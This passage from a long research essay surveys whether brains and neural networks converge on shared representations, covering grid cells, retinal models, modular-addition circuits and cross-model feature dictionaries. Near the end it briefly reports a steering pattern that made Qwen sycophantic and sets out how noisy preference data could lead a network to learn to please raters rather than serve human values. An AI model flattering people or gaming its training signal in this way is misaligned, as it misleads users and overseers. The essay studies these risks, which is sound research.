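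Changing the number of layers after the retina had a different effect. With few layers, the retina's output was a less faithful copy of the image but made the classes easier to separate. Adding layers brought the output closer to a linear copy that kept more information, and the later layers then extracted the relevant features. With no convolutional layer after the retina, the receptive fields varied between runs and were hard to interpret.

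Real retinas vary in a similar way. The most common output cell in the mouse retina seems to detect predators overhead, while the most common one in primates transmits the image fairly linearly. But mice and primates also see different scenes and need vision for different things. Slapik (2025) notes that researchers can give artificial networks of different depths the same data and task, which isn't feasible with animals.

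The experiment shows that a limit on the number of cells can produce the retina's fields, but not that this limit is the real cause. Earlier models had produced centre-surround fields by limiting the number of synapses, or by adding noise and a penalty on firing. Lindsey and colleagues tried noise and a firing penalty in their network, and the fields remained oriented. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) used the same kind of bottleneck with colour images and also found units that one colour excites and another suppresses. The number of these units depended on the width of the bottleneck.

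### Why cells that can't go below zero separate factors

Many neurons respond to one variable, such as position or the direction of an object, instead of a mixture of several. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues argue in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that this follows from two constraints on neural activity: it can't be negative, and it uses energy.

Suppose two factors, *e*₁ and *e*₂, vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, so the average square of each is 1/3. We can measure a code's energy use by the average squared activity, summed over its cells. One code gives each factor its own cell. Another rotates the first code by 45°, so its cells carry (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2 and (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/√2. If activity could be negative, both codes would use 2/3 ≈ 0.67 units of energy, because a rotation doesn't change the length of an activity pattern.

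If activity can't be negative, each cell has to add a constant that lifts its lowest value to zero, as in the explanation of hexagonal grids:

- **Separate cells.** The lowest value is −1, so each cell adds 1 and costs 1/3 + 1² = 4/3. Two cells cost 8/3 ≈ 2.67.
- **Rotated mixtures.** The lowest value is −2/√2 = −√2, so each cell adds √2 and costs 1/3 + 2 = 7/3. Two cells cost 14/3 ≈ 4.67.

For a rotation by any angle *θ*, the cost is 2.67 + 2|sin 2*θ*|, so even slight mixing uses more energy.

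Whittington and colleagues trained networks on data that mixed six independent factors. The networks developed separate groups of units for the factors only when training required nonnegative activity and penalized both activity and weights. Removing the nonnegativity requirement or either penalty led to units that mixed factors.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington proved that if the tuning curves in an optimal nonnegative code differ enough from one another, the code's geometry determines the tuning of single cells. Nonnegativity rules out most of the rotations that would change single-cell tuning without changing the geometry. Two learners that share this constraint and agree in geometry may therefore also agree cell by cell, which their shared geometry alone would give no reason to expect.

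However, the original theorem did not state that each cell's activity must be a linear function of the factors, and a later correction to the paper shows that the theorem fails without this assumption. A brain could represent a mixture with two cells, one active when the mixture is positive and the other when it is negative, instead of raising the mixture above zero. Four such cells can represent both mixtures with a total energy of 0.67, although every cell responds to both factors. The best linear code with equally strong output weights uses 1.33. Splitting the two original factors in the same way would also use 0.67, so representing the factors in separate cells no longer saves energy.

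Retinas split signals between ON and OFF cells. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington found that this saves energy when a signal is usually present but not when it is usually absent, as it is in much of the cortex. The linear theorem may therefore be a better guide to the cortex than to the retina. Genes can also give cells separate roles, so a brain cell that tracks one variable isn't always evidence of pressure to save energy. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) gives the example of dopamine neurons.

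#### The data still matter

The best code depends on the data as well as on physical constraints. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) showed that whether two factors are best encoded in separate cells can depend on rare combinations of their values.

A cell that responds to *e*₁ + *e*₂ has to add a constant equal to minus the lowest value of the sum. If both factors can be −1 at once, the constant is 2, which contributes 2² = 4 to the energy, while two separate cells contribute only 1² + 1² = 2. But if the factors are never both low, and the sum never falls below −1.4, the mixed cell's constant contributes 1.4² = 1.96. Mixing then uses slightly less energy, provided the factors are still uncorrelated. In one test, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

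The researchers use this to explain why grid cells' firing patterns shift towards rewards in some experiments but not in others. If rewards can turn up anywhere, position and reward vary independently over their full ranges, and it is more efficient to encode them in separate cells. Cells that encode both can be more efficient if rewards are always in the same places.

### What does experience contribute?

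*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that trained vision networks explained 57% more of the explainable variance in the human inferior temporal cortex than untrained ones, so the untrained networks must have reached almost two thirds of the trained networks' score. Reweighting the networks' features improved the match by a further 124%, so training on object recognition had produced useful features but did not weight them as the brain does.

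An untrained network differs from a newborn animal, though, because its weights are random, while selection has shaped the animal's genes for hundreds of millions of years. Training a network may therefore correspond to evolution as well as learning, and a structure present at birth could still reflect the world the animal's ancestors lived in.

Rat pups develop some of the brain structure used for navigation before they start navigating. Within a module of grid cells, the same pattern of activity returns after a long enough movement in either of two directions. The possible patterns therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, just as the patterns for heading form a ring. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, found rings by the ninth day after birth and tori by the tenth. At that age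 the pups' eyes and ears were still closed, and they couldn't yet walk on four legs. According to a seminar abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the pups were asleep during the recordings, so the activity was not a response to moving around.

The pups began to explore at about 15 or 16 days. Over the following week, the internal maps lined up with landmarks, and single cells started firing at stable, regularly spaced places. Ten-day-old pups can already smell and feel touch, so they have had some sensory experience, but they had the torus before they had explored any space.

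The task of tracking position may itself require a torus, which would be another possible explanation besides experience and physical constraints. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that walking north and then east leads to the same place as walking east and then north. It assumes that the code for position shares this property, that the code can shift smoothly in either direction without reaching an edge, and that firing rates are limited. Under these assumptions, a two-dimensional code must be a torus and a one-dimensional code a ring. This reasoning doesn't explain hexagonal firing fields, which appeared in the paper's simulations only when the torus was of intermediate size. Small tori gave diffuse fields and large ones gave squarer fields.

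#### Animals and people with unusual experience

In *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023) raised rats for their first few months inside opaque spheres, without corners or straight walls. As adults they still had grid cells, though some rats may have needed a few days in an ordinary space before the cells fired in a stable pattern. In *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics*, young rats raised in spheres had stable place cells on their first run along a straight track, but their place fields were longer and each cell carried less information about position than in rats raised in boxes.

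Experience may have a larger effect in people. *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people* compares brain activity in sighted and early blind people during imagined navigation. The same brain regions were active in both groups, but activity in the entorhinal cortex had sixfold symmetry in sighted people, as expected from hexagonal grids, and fourfold symmetry in early blind people. The researchers suggest that blind people may navigate more from their own point of view, but they note that the imagined setting, a clock face, could have contributed to the difference.

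Two network models also suggest that experience plays a role. According to LIDo's *From movement to cognitive maps*, a network that learned to predict what a developing rat would see next formed direction-tuned units before place-tuned ones, as young rats do. Balasubramanian's *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports a network that predicts what an animal will sense next from its movements and incomplete earlier observations. The network developed both grid and place cells in 1,000 different configurations, without being given either type. The amount of noise and missing input determined the balance between the two.

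Together with the findings in rat pups, these results suggest that experience mainly links an existing structure to the outside world and adjusts its details. The evidence is strongest for the torus and much weaker for the hexagonal firing of single cells, which appears only after pups start to explore.

### Varying both causes

Researchers can separate the two causes by comparing learners whose environment statistics and physical constraints are each similar or different. The table groups some known results by these two factors.

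| | Similar constraints | Different constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Similar statistics | Vision networks that differ only in their random starting weights share some dimensions | The retina's fields change with the number of output cells; units mix factors when there is no energy cost |
| Different statistics | Rats raised in spheres still form grid cells; a network trained on random odours develops much of the fly's wiring; early blind people have fourfold symmetry | A language model's features for counting characters resemble a mouse's place cells |

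If learners that differ only in their constraints still converge, the environment or the task is probably the cause. If learners that differ only in their environment's statistics still converge, shared constraints or the task are more likely causes. The smell circuit fits the second case well, since glomeruli formed without natural odours but not without excitatory wiring.

The evidence is best for the top right of the table, because researchers can change one constraint in a network and keep everything else the same. They can't do this in animals, so nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial networks.

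The bottom left has little animal evidence. The study of place cells in sphere-raised rats used five rats per group. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields* found that cells tuned to walls were already largely adult-like in 17-day-old rats, but these rats had grown up in rectangular cages, and nobody had tested rats raised in circular ones. Raising an animal in a sphere also changes only its own experience, not the environments in which its ancestors evolved.

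The bottom right has the fewest examples. Most image classifiers don't clearly belong there, because they learn from scenes that resemble what animals see and their units can't output negative values. The language model is a more convincing example, but nobody designed that comparison to test this question, and the match is only in tuning.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues varied both causes in a small artificial task. Their network saw an image with one bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions it was in and its position within that region. When activity had to be nonnegative and energy use was penalized, the network used separate units for the two answers if every region could occur with every position. The units became mixed when the researchers removed the extreme combinations, but not when they removed those along the diagonal. Without the penalties, the units were mixed even when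 the two answers were independent. Separate units therefore required both suitable data and the penalties. A similar experiment with natural images, followed by a comparison with brain recordings, would fill much of the table.

### How far the agreement should extend

If a shared constraint explains why two learners converge, there is less reason to expect a system without that constraint to converge with them. Many artificial networks share some of the brain's constraints, such as nonnegative activity and a penalty on large weights. But most have no penalty on activity, and many contain layers whose activity can be negative.

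Such a system could represent position and the distance to an object as accurately as a rat does, but with units that each respond to a mixture of the two. Someone looking for units like the rat's cells would find none, although a suitable rotation would recover both variables. Here the constraint affects how a learner stores the variables, but the learners still represent the same ones.

Other constraints affect which information a learner keeps. In the networks with a narrow retina, the depth of later processing changed how much of the image the first two layers preserved, even though all the networks were trained on the same photographs and task. If an animal discards a detail because it has too few cells to keep it, an artificial network with thousands of times as many units may keep that detail and come to rely on it. People who compared the two only on the details they share would miss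 this difference.

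## Does agreement between circuits support agreement between concepts?

The last step of the argument goes from shared circuits to shared concepts. Suppose flies, mice and artificial networks did arrive at the same circuits independently. Whether this supports shared concepts depends on how likely this would be if learners didn't share concepts.

### How much can five cases add?

Suppose a given brain-like circuit has a 90% chance of appearing in a trained network if capable learners share most of their concepts, and a 30% chance if they don't. Finding that circuit then multiplies the odds of shared concepts by the likelihood ratio, 90/30 = 3. If the five best-known cases (edge detectors, centre-surround fields, grid cells, the compass and the smell circuit) were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243. Someone who started at 10 to 1 against shared concepts would end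 at about 24 to 1 in favour.

But if a single cause produces either all five circuits or none, the first circuit is worth 3 to 1 and the other four add nothing. Even a small chance of such a cause greatly lowers the combined ratio. Suppose that, if concepts aren't shared, there is a 10% chance that one cause produces all five circuits, while each circuit still has a 30% chance of appearing overall. The chance of seeing all five then rises from 0.2% to 10%, and the ratio falls from 243 to about 6.

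Several factors could be a shared cause. Nonnegative activity or wiring was essential for both the hexagonal grids and the glomeruli, and most vision networks have nonnegative activity too. Cueva helped train both the compass network and one of the grid-cell networks, and both were trained with a penalty on activity. Neuroscientists had also described all five structures before anyone found them in a network, so researchers knew what to look for.

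The 3 to 1 figure also combines two different rivals to the view that concepts are universal. The first holds that the resemblances are mostly artefacts of modelling. The second holds that circuits for position, heading and edges really do converge, because these problems have few good solutions, but that concepts don't. This second rival predicts brain-like circuits just as strongly as the universal-concepts view does. Suppose all three views start out equally likely, and each brain-like circuit has a 90% chance of appearing under the two views with real convergence and a 30% chance under the artefact view. After five independent cases, the artefact view has fallen to 0.2% and the other two stand at almost 50% each.

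The probability of universal concepts has therefore risen from 33% to 50%, and more circuits could not raise it further. Together, the five cases have a likelihood ratio of 2, not 243. The probabilities are invented, but the ceiling doesn't depend on their exact values. Evidence can raise the probability above that ceiling only if it is unlikely under the second rival.

### The case for the inference

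One reason to expect convergence at higher levels is that the same pressures act there. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell argue that limited energy and nonnegative firing affect which algorithm a network learns, as well as how single neurons respond. In one example, a network has to sort four points at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. A third coordinate separates the two classes by a distance Δ. When Δ is large, the network uses this coordinate and needs only two units, but when Δ is small, it uses one unit for each point. Whittington and Dorrell show that limiting energy use can explain the switch, presumably because amplifying a small difference takes large weights. They concede that their general thesis is "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where the brain's algorithm is unknown.

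Another reason is that learners build later representations from earlier ones. Shared parts make shared concepts possible, but learners can still combine those parts in a huge number of ways. Ten yes-or-no features distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of input, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to choose which kinds belong to a category. Yamins and Nayebi proved that agreement spreads from the last layer back to the earlier ones, which is the opposite direction.

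The most specific reason is that brains may reuse spatial codes for abstract knowledge. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system*, trained a network to predict its next observation as it moved through many grid-shaped worlds with the same layout but different objects. The network developed grid-like units that kept the same code across worlds, and place-like units that combined this code with the objects. The layout could equally describe something other than space. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart, whether they are rooms or musical notes.

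*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) goes further and treats conceptual thought as a form of internalised navigation. If this is right, grid circuits are part of how a learner handles concepts, and finding one in another learner would be some evidence about how that learner thinks.

### Grid-like signals in human brains

Researchers can rarely record grid cells directly in people, so they look for an indirect sign in fMRI. The lattice has three axes, 60° apart. If a person moves in direction *θ* and the lattice has orientation *φ*, the signal should contain a component proportional to

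cos(6(*θ* − *φ*)),

which is highest when the movement follows an axis and lowest 30° away from one. Researchers estimate *φ* from part of the data and test for the pattern in the rest.

Constantinescu and colleagues (2016) looked for this sign in a space of imaginary birds. As Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020) describe the task in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, the birds varied in neck length and leg length, so changing both at a fixed ratio was like walking in a straight line. Participants learned which birds went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined it continuing for four more, and chose the symbol they would have reached. The sixfold pattern appeared in several regions, including the entorhinal cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in valuing options.

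Other researchers have reported similar signals for quite different spaces. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* reports a signal for value, and *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* reports a signal that held across two contexts in a task with imaginary molecules. *Spatially Periodic Computation in the Entorhinal-Hippocampal Circuit During Navigation* reports a sixfold signal in the entorhinal cortex and a threefold one in the hippocampus during a conceptual task.

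In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) looked for a grid-like code for emotions, which people tend to arrange by pleasantness and intensity. Eighteen people watched faces change expression or read pairs of phrases. In the prefrontal region, activity patterns for movements along the same axes correlated at 0.080, versus 0.073 for movements 30° apart. The difference is small but statistically significant, and symmetries other than sixfold showed no such effect. A lattice orientation estimated from phrases also fit the data from faces, and vice versa, although one of these two transfers failed when the researchers mapped the emotions by a different method.

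#### The replication record

Ma and Kragel found no signal in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are best known. They point out that their scans of this region were noisier. The region is hard to image in general. In the notes to *Figure 2* (2016), the brain map from the bird study, Constantinescu explains that the team ran a noise-removal tool only on the entorhinal data, because the tool weakened the signal elsewhere.

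Even for ordinary navigation, the signal is unreliable. *Failure to replicate detection of grid‐cell like representations in human fMRI* (Kransberg, Markus and colleagues, 2025) tested 64 adults as they moved through a virtual room and found an average signal of almost exactly zero (0.002, standard deviation 0.091). The result is preliminary, from a conference abstract, but the sample was larger than in most of the positive studies. *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space* reports an entorhinal signal when people watched someone else navigate, but not when they retraced the path themselves. In *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people*, the sixfold signal in sighted people appeared only after the researchers analysed the two hemispheres separately.

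Kaya and colleagues looked for the pattern in vowels, which differ mainly along two acoustic dimensions. They played 22 Italian speakers artificial vowels that glided in 30 directions through this space, and found no dominant symmetry in their EEGs. The brain seemed to represent the vowels by their phonetic features instead. The bird study used fMRI, which measures something different from EEG, so this isn't a direct failure to replicate it.

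The location of the signal also varies. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* focused on the parietal cortex. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* reports a consistent signal for only two of the lattice orientations estimated from different regions. If a signal in any of five regions counts as a success, and each independent test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. Researchers can correct for the number of regions they test within a study, but not for the regions other teams chose.

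It is also unclear whether grid cells cause the signal. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* used simulations to show that cells tuned to heading would explain it best if their preferred directions line up with the grid lattice. The strength of the signal also depended heavily on the path people took.

Together, these studies make it fairly plausible that human brains reuse some spatial machinery for abstract two-dimensional spaces, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for grid cells in rodents, and it covers only one species. In most of these tasks, the experimenters also built the two dimensions, such as a bird's neck and leg length, into the stimuli. A grid-like signal for those dimensions can't show that people's own concepts have this form, and it doesn't determine which birds count as swans.

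### Geometry that most concepts lack

Heading is circular, position on the ground has two dimensions, and the orientation of an edge repeats every half turn. These facts hold for any learner and greatly restrict which codes are useful. In *Probable nature of higher-dimensional symmetries underlying mammalian grid-cell activity patterns*, Mathis, Stemmler and Herz (2015) derived the lattice that gives the best spatial resolution and found that it depends on the number of dimensions. It is hexagonal on a surface, but for an animal that moves freely in three dimensions it is face-centered cubic, like stacked oranges.

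Networks also learn such geometry on tasks that don't involve physical space. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that networks trained on this task regularly arrange the numbers in a circle. The circle needs only two dimensions, whereas a standard account of classifiers predicts that *P* possible answers will spread over *P* − 1. A fly's compass and an arithmetic network can both contain a ring because both problems are circular, even though one involves turning and the other addition.

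Most concepts don't come with a fixed geometry. A step north and a step east lead to the same place in either order, which is part of why a grid code is useful. But insulting someone and then apologising affects a friendship differently from apologising and then insulting them. Nobody knows how many dimensions "promise" has, or whether the question has an answer. This lack of a fixed geometry gives the second rival in the calculation above a good explanation for why convergence might stop at simple variables.

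### One function, many representations

Two learners that do the same thing can still have very different representations, as two examples from Braun and colleagues show. In the first, they chose weights that let a two-layer linear network place items in a hierarchy perfectly while its internal representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. In the second, they retrained a nonlinear network for recognising handwritten digits until its activity for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. Its answers on the training images did not change.

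A network with one inner unit shows why robustness to noise in the weights rules out such solutions. Its output is *w*₂*w*₁*x*, and suppose it has to output 1 when *x* is 1. Both (*w*₁, *w*₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) work. Noise of variance 0.01 in the input causes an average squared error of 0.01 in either network, because only the product of the weights matters. Independent noise of the same variance in each weight causes an average squared error of

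0.01(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) + 0.01²,

which is about 0.02 for the first network and 1.00 for the second. Whittington and Dorrell point out that penalising large weights during training also removes the freedom. Since brains have noisy connections and developers often penalise large weights, real learners are probably much less free than the elephants suggest.

This supports the claim that learners with the same task will share representations. It gives much less support to the inference from circuits to concepts, because a network's function can change entirely in its later layers while the earlier ones stay the same. Braun and colleagues also simulated the common test of using one network's activity to predict another's. The score depended mainly on each network's type of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. A network that keeps a lot of irrelevant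 information can predict another's activity well while doing a different task.

### Small networks that learn arithmetic

Modular addition is a good test of universality because researchers can often work out the whole algorithm a small network uses. By 2023 they had described two algorithms that place the numbers around a circle. On a clock face, 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°. To add them, the "Clock" algorithm adds the angles and gets 240°, which is 8. The "Pizza" algorithm averages the two points and gets a point in the direction of 4. The averages for 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 fall on the same line through the centre, as does the average for 9 + 11, which also makes 8, so the line identifies the sum. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which is on every line and doesn't identify the sum. Networks solve such problems by using several circles, each with the numbers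 in a different order.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that networks thought to use two different algorithms do not really differ. If small changes in design could switch a network between algorithms, that would count against universality even for simple sums. They analysed all the units that share a circle as a group instead of one at a time, including in the original trained models. In both supposed types of network, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in the first layer, and the points formed the disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so they suggest that networks learn either one universal shape or a projection of it.

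McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe what the networks share in more abstract terms. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct answer. In an exact version for sums up to 90, an answer that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. The networks' sets are fuzzier, and different networks use different circles. The networks do agree at this level, but such agreement is easier to find because an abstract description fits more networks than a detailed one.

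*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied a broader family of tasks, in which a network must combine two operations, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Mathematicians have a complete list of the basic ways to write such operations as matrices. The networks seemed to use entries from this list, but 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights used different entries, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality (shared principles) without strong universality (the same features in every network). McCracken and colleagues report that a later team studied the reordering task under identical conditions and identified a different algorithm, so even the shared principle is in dispute.

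A defender of natural abstractions could welcome these results, since they fit the second reply's prediction that different learners use different parts of one discrete set. But a theorem guarantees that the set is discrete and complete in this case, and no such theorem exists for concepts like "tool" or "friend". The natural latent theorem doesn't show that natural abstractions form a discrete set.

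### How far the inference reaches

Circuit evidence should count for most where the concept is close to what the circuit computes, and for less as the distance grows.

**Physical magnitudes**, such as position, direction and pitch, have the best support. Animals and networks both represent them, and Whittington and colleagues cite evidence that rodents' place and grid cells can also respond to sound frequency. A circuit that tracks heading already represents heading, so little further inference is needed. But a person's concept of north involves much more than heading, including maps and other places.

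**Objects**, such as trees and dogs, have moderate support, but little of it comes from circuits. Pigeons can learn to sort pictures into categories, and *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reviews how their brains do it. The birds may be responding to visual elements that members of a category share, which need not amount to a human concept of a tree. The semantic dimensions that vision networks share with one another and with people are better evidence, because the second rival wouldn't predict them, although these dimensions come from photographs that people chose.

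**Social kinds**, such as friend, leader and money, have weak support as universal abstractions. The grid-like signals for social and emotional spaces were recorded in people, who already share these concepts. The signals suggest how a human brain might store such knowledge, but not that a learner outside human society would acquire it. Language models learn social concepts from human text, so they aren't independent evidence.

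Agreement between circuits gives almost no support to agreement about **moral terms**, such as fair and cruel. None of the grid-code experiments described here tested moral terms. The pleasantness of an emotion is a poor substitute, since revenge can be pleasant and a just punishment painful. People disagree about how to apply moral terms even though their visual and navigational circuits are nearly identical. Universal concepts and the second rival predict those circuits equally well, so for moral terms the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

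## What convergence would mean for predicting, interpreting and aligning AI

Using convergence to predict or interpret AI systems doesn't require them to share human moral concepts. To predict what a new system will represent, researchers need particular features to recur in systems nobody has examined. To reuse an interpretation tool, they only need the features of two existing models to correspond, and neither model has to resemble a brain. Alignment requires the most, because a system's concept of what people want has to match the human one even in untested situations, and the system also has to act on that concept.

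### Predicting a new system's concepts

The suggestion that brains might contain high-low frequency detectors came close to being a successful forecast, but it was too vague. A full forecast for a new image classifier might be that, about 30% of the way through its layers, some units will respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and that together they will cover all orientations. The forecast would fail if the classifier worked well without such units. It should also include features the classifier will lack, because anyone who lists enough common features will get some right.

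Language models with different designs offer a similar test. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba. Both process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer can look back at each earlier token directly, while Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text. Transformers are known to have an induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "Curie" when "Marie" appears again. The circuit stores information about each token together with the token before it, then looks up the pair later.

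Someone who knew only about transformers could have predicted that Mamba would also store and look up pairs, and it does, mainly in one of its 24 layers. But nobody had predicted one detail of the algorithm, that Mamba stores each pair one token late, and the researchers can't explain it. They were also looking for this circuit and judged the similarity without a quantitative measure.

The location of features was also fairly predictable. The best match for a feature in one of Pythia's 12 layers was usually at about the same relative depth in Mamba. But both models had learned from the same text, so the comparison doesn't show whether researchers could predict the concepts a model would learn from different data.

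### Do feature dictionaries transfer?

Researchers often interpret a language model with the feature dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Labelling the features takes a lot of work, so a dictionary that worked for many models would be valuable. But even two dictionaries for the same model can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The dictionaries differed only in their random starting weights, yet they shared just 30% of their features.

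The features that don't reappear seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but many reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing these unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details, such as punctuation or fragments of words.

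Some instability may arise because the same thing can be described equally well in several ways. Suppose a model uses three dimensions for a group of related patterns. One dictionary might have a feature along each axis, while another has features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The features within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets cover the same three dimensions. But the highest cosine similarity between features from different sets is 0.67, so none would count as a match under the study's threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features tend to occupy the same part of the space in different dictionaries. Like *aω* + *bT*, they may be fairly arbitrary mixtures, which should be rare if the natural abstraction view is right.

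These differences between dictionaries provide a baseline for comparing models. For each feature in Pythia, Wang, Ge and colleagues found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it over a million tokens. They also compared Pythia with a second Pythia model, and with a second dictionary for the original model:

| What differed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the dictionary's random start | 0.806 |
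| The model's random start and the order of its training data | 0.725 |
| The architecture | 0.681 |

Random features averaged below 0.2. The Mamba comparison falls 0.32 short of a perfect match. A new dictionary alone accounts for 0.19 of this, retraining the model for another 0.08, and the new architecture for only 0.04. This is good evidence that architecture makes little difference to most features when the training text is the same.

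Simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark, matched best. More complex features often shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. In one weak match, the Pythia feature responded to kinds of intellectual work, and the Mamba feature responded to long words related to books, videos and events. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. The researchers couldn't identify any feature as belonging to only one architecture, because a low correlation can mean either a missing concept or a different emphasis. The weaker agreement on complex features is a problem for alignment, since a concept such as fairness is likely to be complex.

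Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features also have similar positions relative to one another. They paired each feature with its best match in another model, then dropped pairs that mainly responded to things like punctuation or shared no top keyword. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. For the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models from Google, the remaining features scored 0.70 on a measure that allows for rotating and stretching each space, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The same features scored only 0.195 on RSA, which compares the distances between features.

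The first layer of each model never matched significantly. A group of 21 country features also did not match significantly between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, although country features did match between two Pythia models. Because Lan and colleagues discarded most feature pairs, their results support a shared core of features but not a complete shared dictionary.

### One tool for several models

Newer methods build the correspondence into training. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four small language models from different developers. Like the joint dictionary for vision networks, it favours features that help reconstruct every model's activity. It explained 96.6% as much of the models' activity as separate dictionaries did. They then froze the dictionary and connected it to models not used in its training. It explained 97% to 101% as much of these models'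 activity as their own dictionaries did.

Clear labels transferred well between models, but only 30% of the features had a clear label in any model. The features' roles transferred less well, with scores for each role having an average correlation between models of 0.52 when based on inputs and 0.48 when based on outputs. A clear label from one model is therefore a good guide to what a feature responds to in another, but researchers still have to check how the second model uses that feature.

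Some pairs of models are also much harder to connect. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) fitted linear maps between Llama's activity and that of nine other models, then tested whether the maps could pick out the matching text from 4,096 candidates. They succeeded at least 98% of the time for four models and less than 5% for the other five. One of those five was a Gemma 3 model, but a smaller Gemma 3 model worked in the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained. A linear map may therefore miss correspondences that other methods can find.

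Classifiers transferred well between the compatible models. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to make nine distinctions, such as positive versus negative sentiment, from the activity of four models, then applied them unchanged to a fifth model, OLMo. Given one example from each side of a distinction, the classifiers ranked the two correctly 95.9% of the time on average, compared with 96.6% on the original models. Some of the distinctions were easy, though. For example, the toxicity test compared toxic comments with news articles, which differ in many other ways.

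They also reused a tool that other researchers had built to put the activity of one model, Qwen2.5, into words. Using these descriptions, a classifier correctly identified which of the nine kinds of text the model was reading in 95% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 85% for OLMo. Nearly all of the drop came from sentiment, which the classifier recognised in only 6% of cases for OLMo.

The features that don't transfer between models may be the ones a safety auditor most needs to find. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained dictionaries that reserve some features for each of two models and share the rest. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which controlled censorship, in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.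 With a standard shared dictionary for Qwen and Llama, they found only one broad version of the Communist Party feature.

Nobody could have predicted such model-specific features from brains or older networks without knowing the models' training data and their developers' aims. The method also produces false positives, so some features it assigns to one model may exist in both. Some worrying behaviours are also shared between models. When the researchers used the shared features to translate a pattern for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) from Llama to Qwen, it made Qwen sycophantic too.

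### Alignment by default

If human values are a natural abstraction, an AI system might learn them without anyone having to define them. Wentworth describes how this could happen in *Alignment By Default* (2020):

1. A network learns to predict its data. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but nobody would know how to find them. Real networks can't track every molecule, and they represent concepts such as "tree" simply enough for researchers to find them. Wentworth expects the same for human values, which are a property of people much as branching patterns are a property of trees.
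2. Developers train the network further on data about what people want. Such data are always an imperfect proxy for human values. But if the network already has a simple concept of those values, using it may be the easiest way to do well.

The data in the second step have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the network to learn how people produced them. Suppose raters choose between pairs of answers, and in 5% of pairs they prefer the answer that serves them worse, perhaps because it is flattering. They also press the wrong button 20% of the time. Each pair in which they prefer the worse answer then gives an average of 1.2 bits of evidence that the goal is to please raters (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, since log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2), which is 0.06 bits per comparison when averaged over all pairs. If the network initially favours human values by 12 bits, or about 4,000 to 1, this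 advantage disappears after 200 comparisons.

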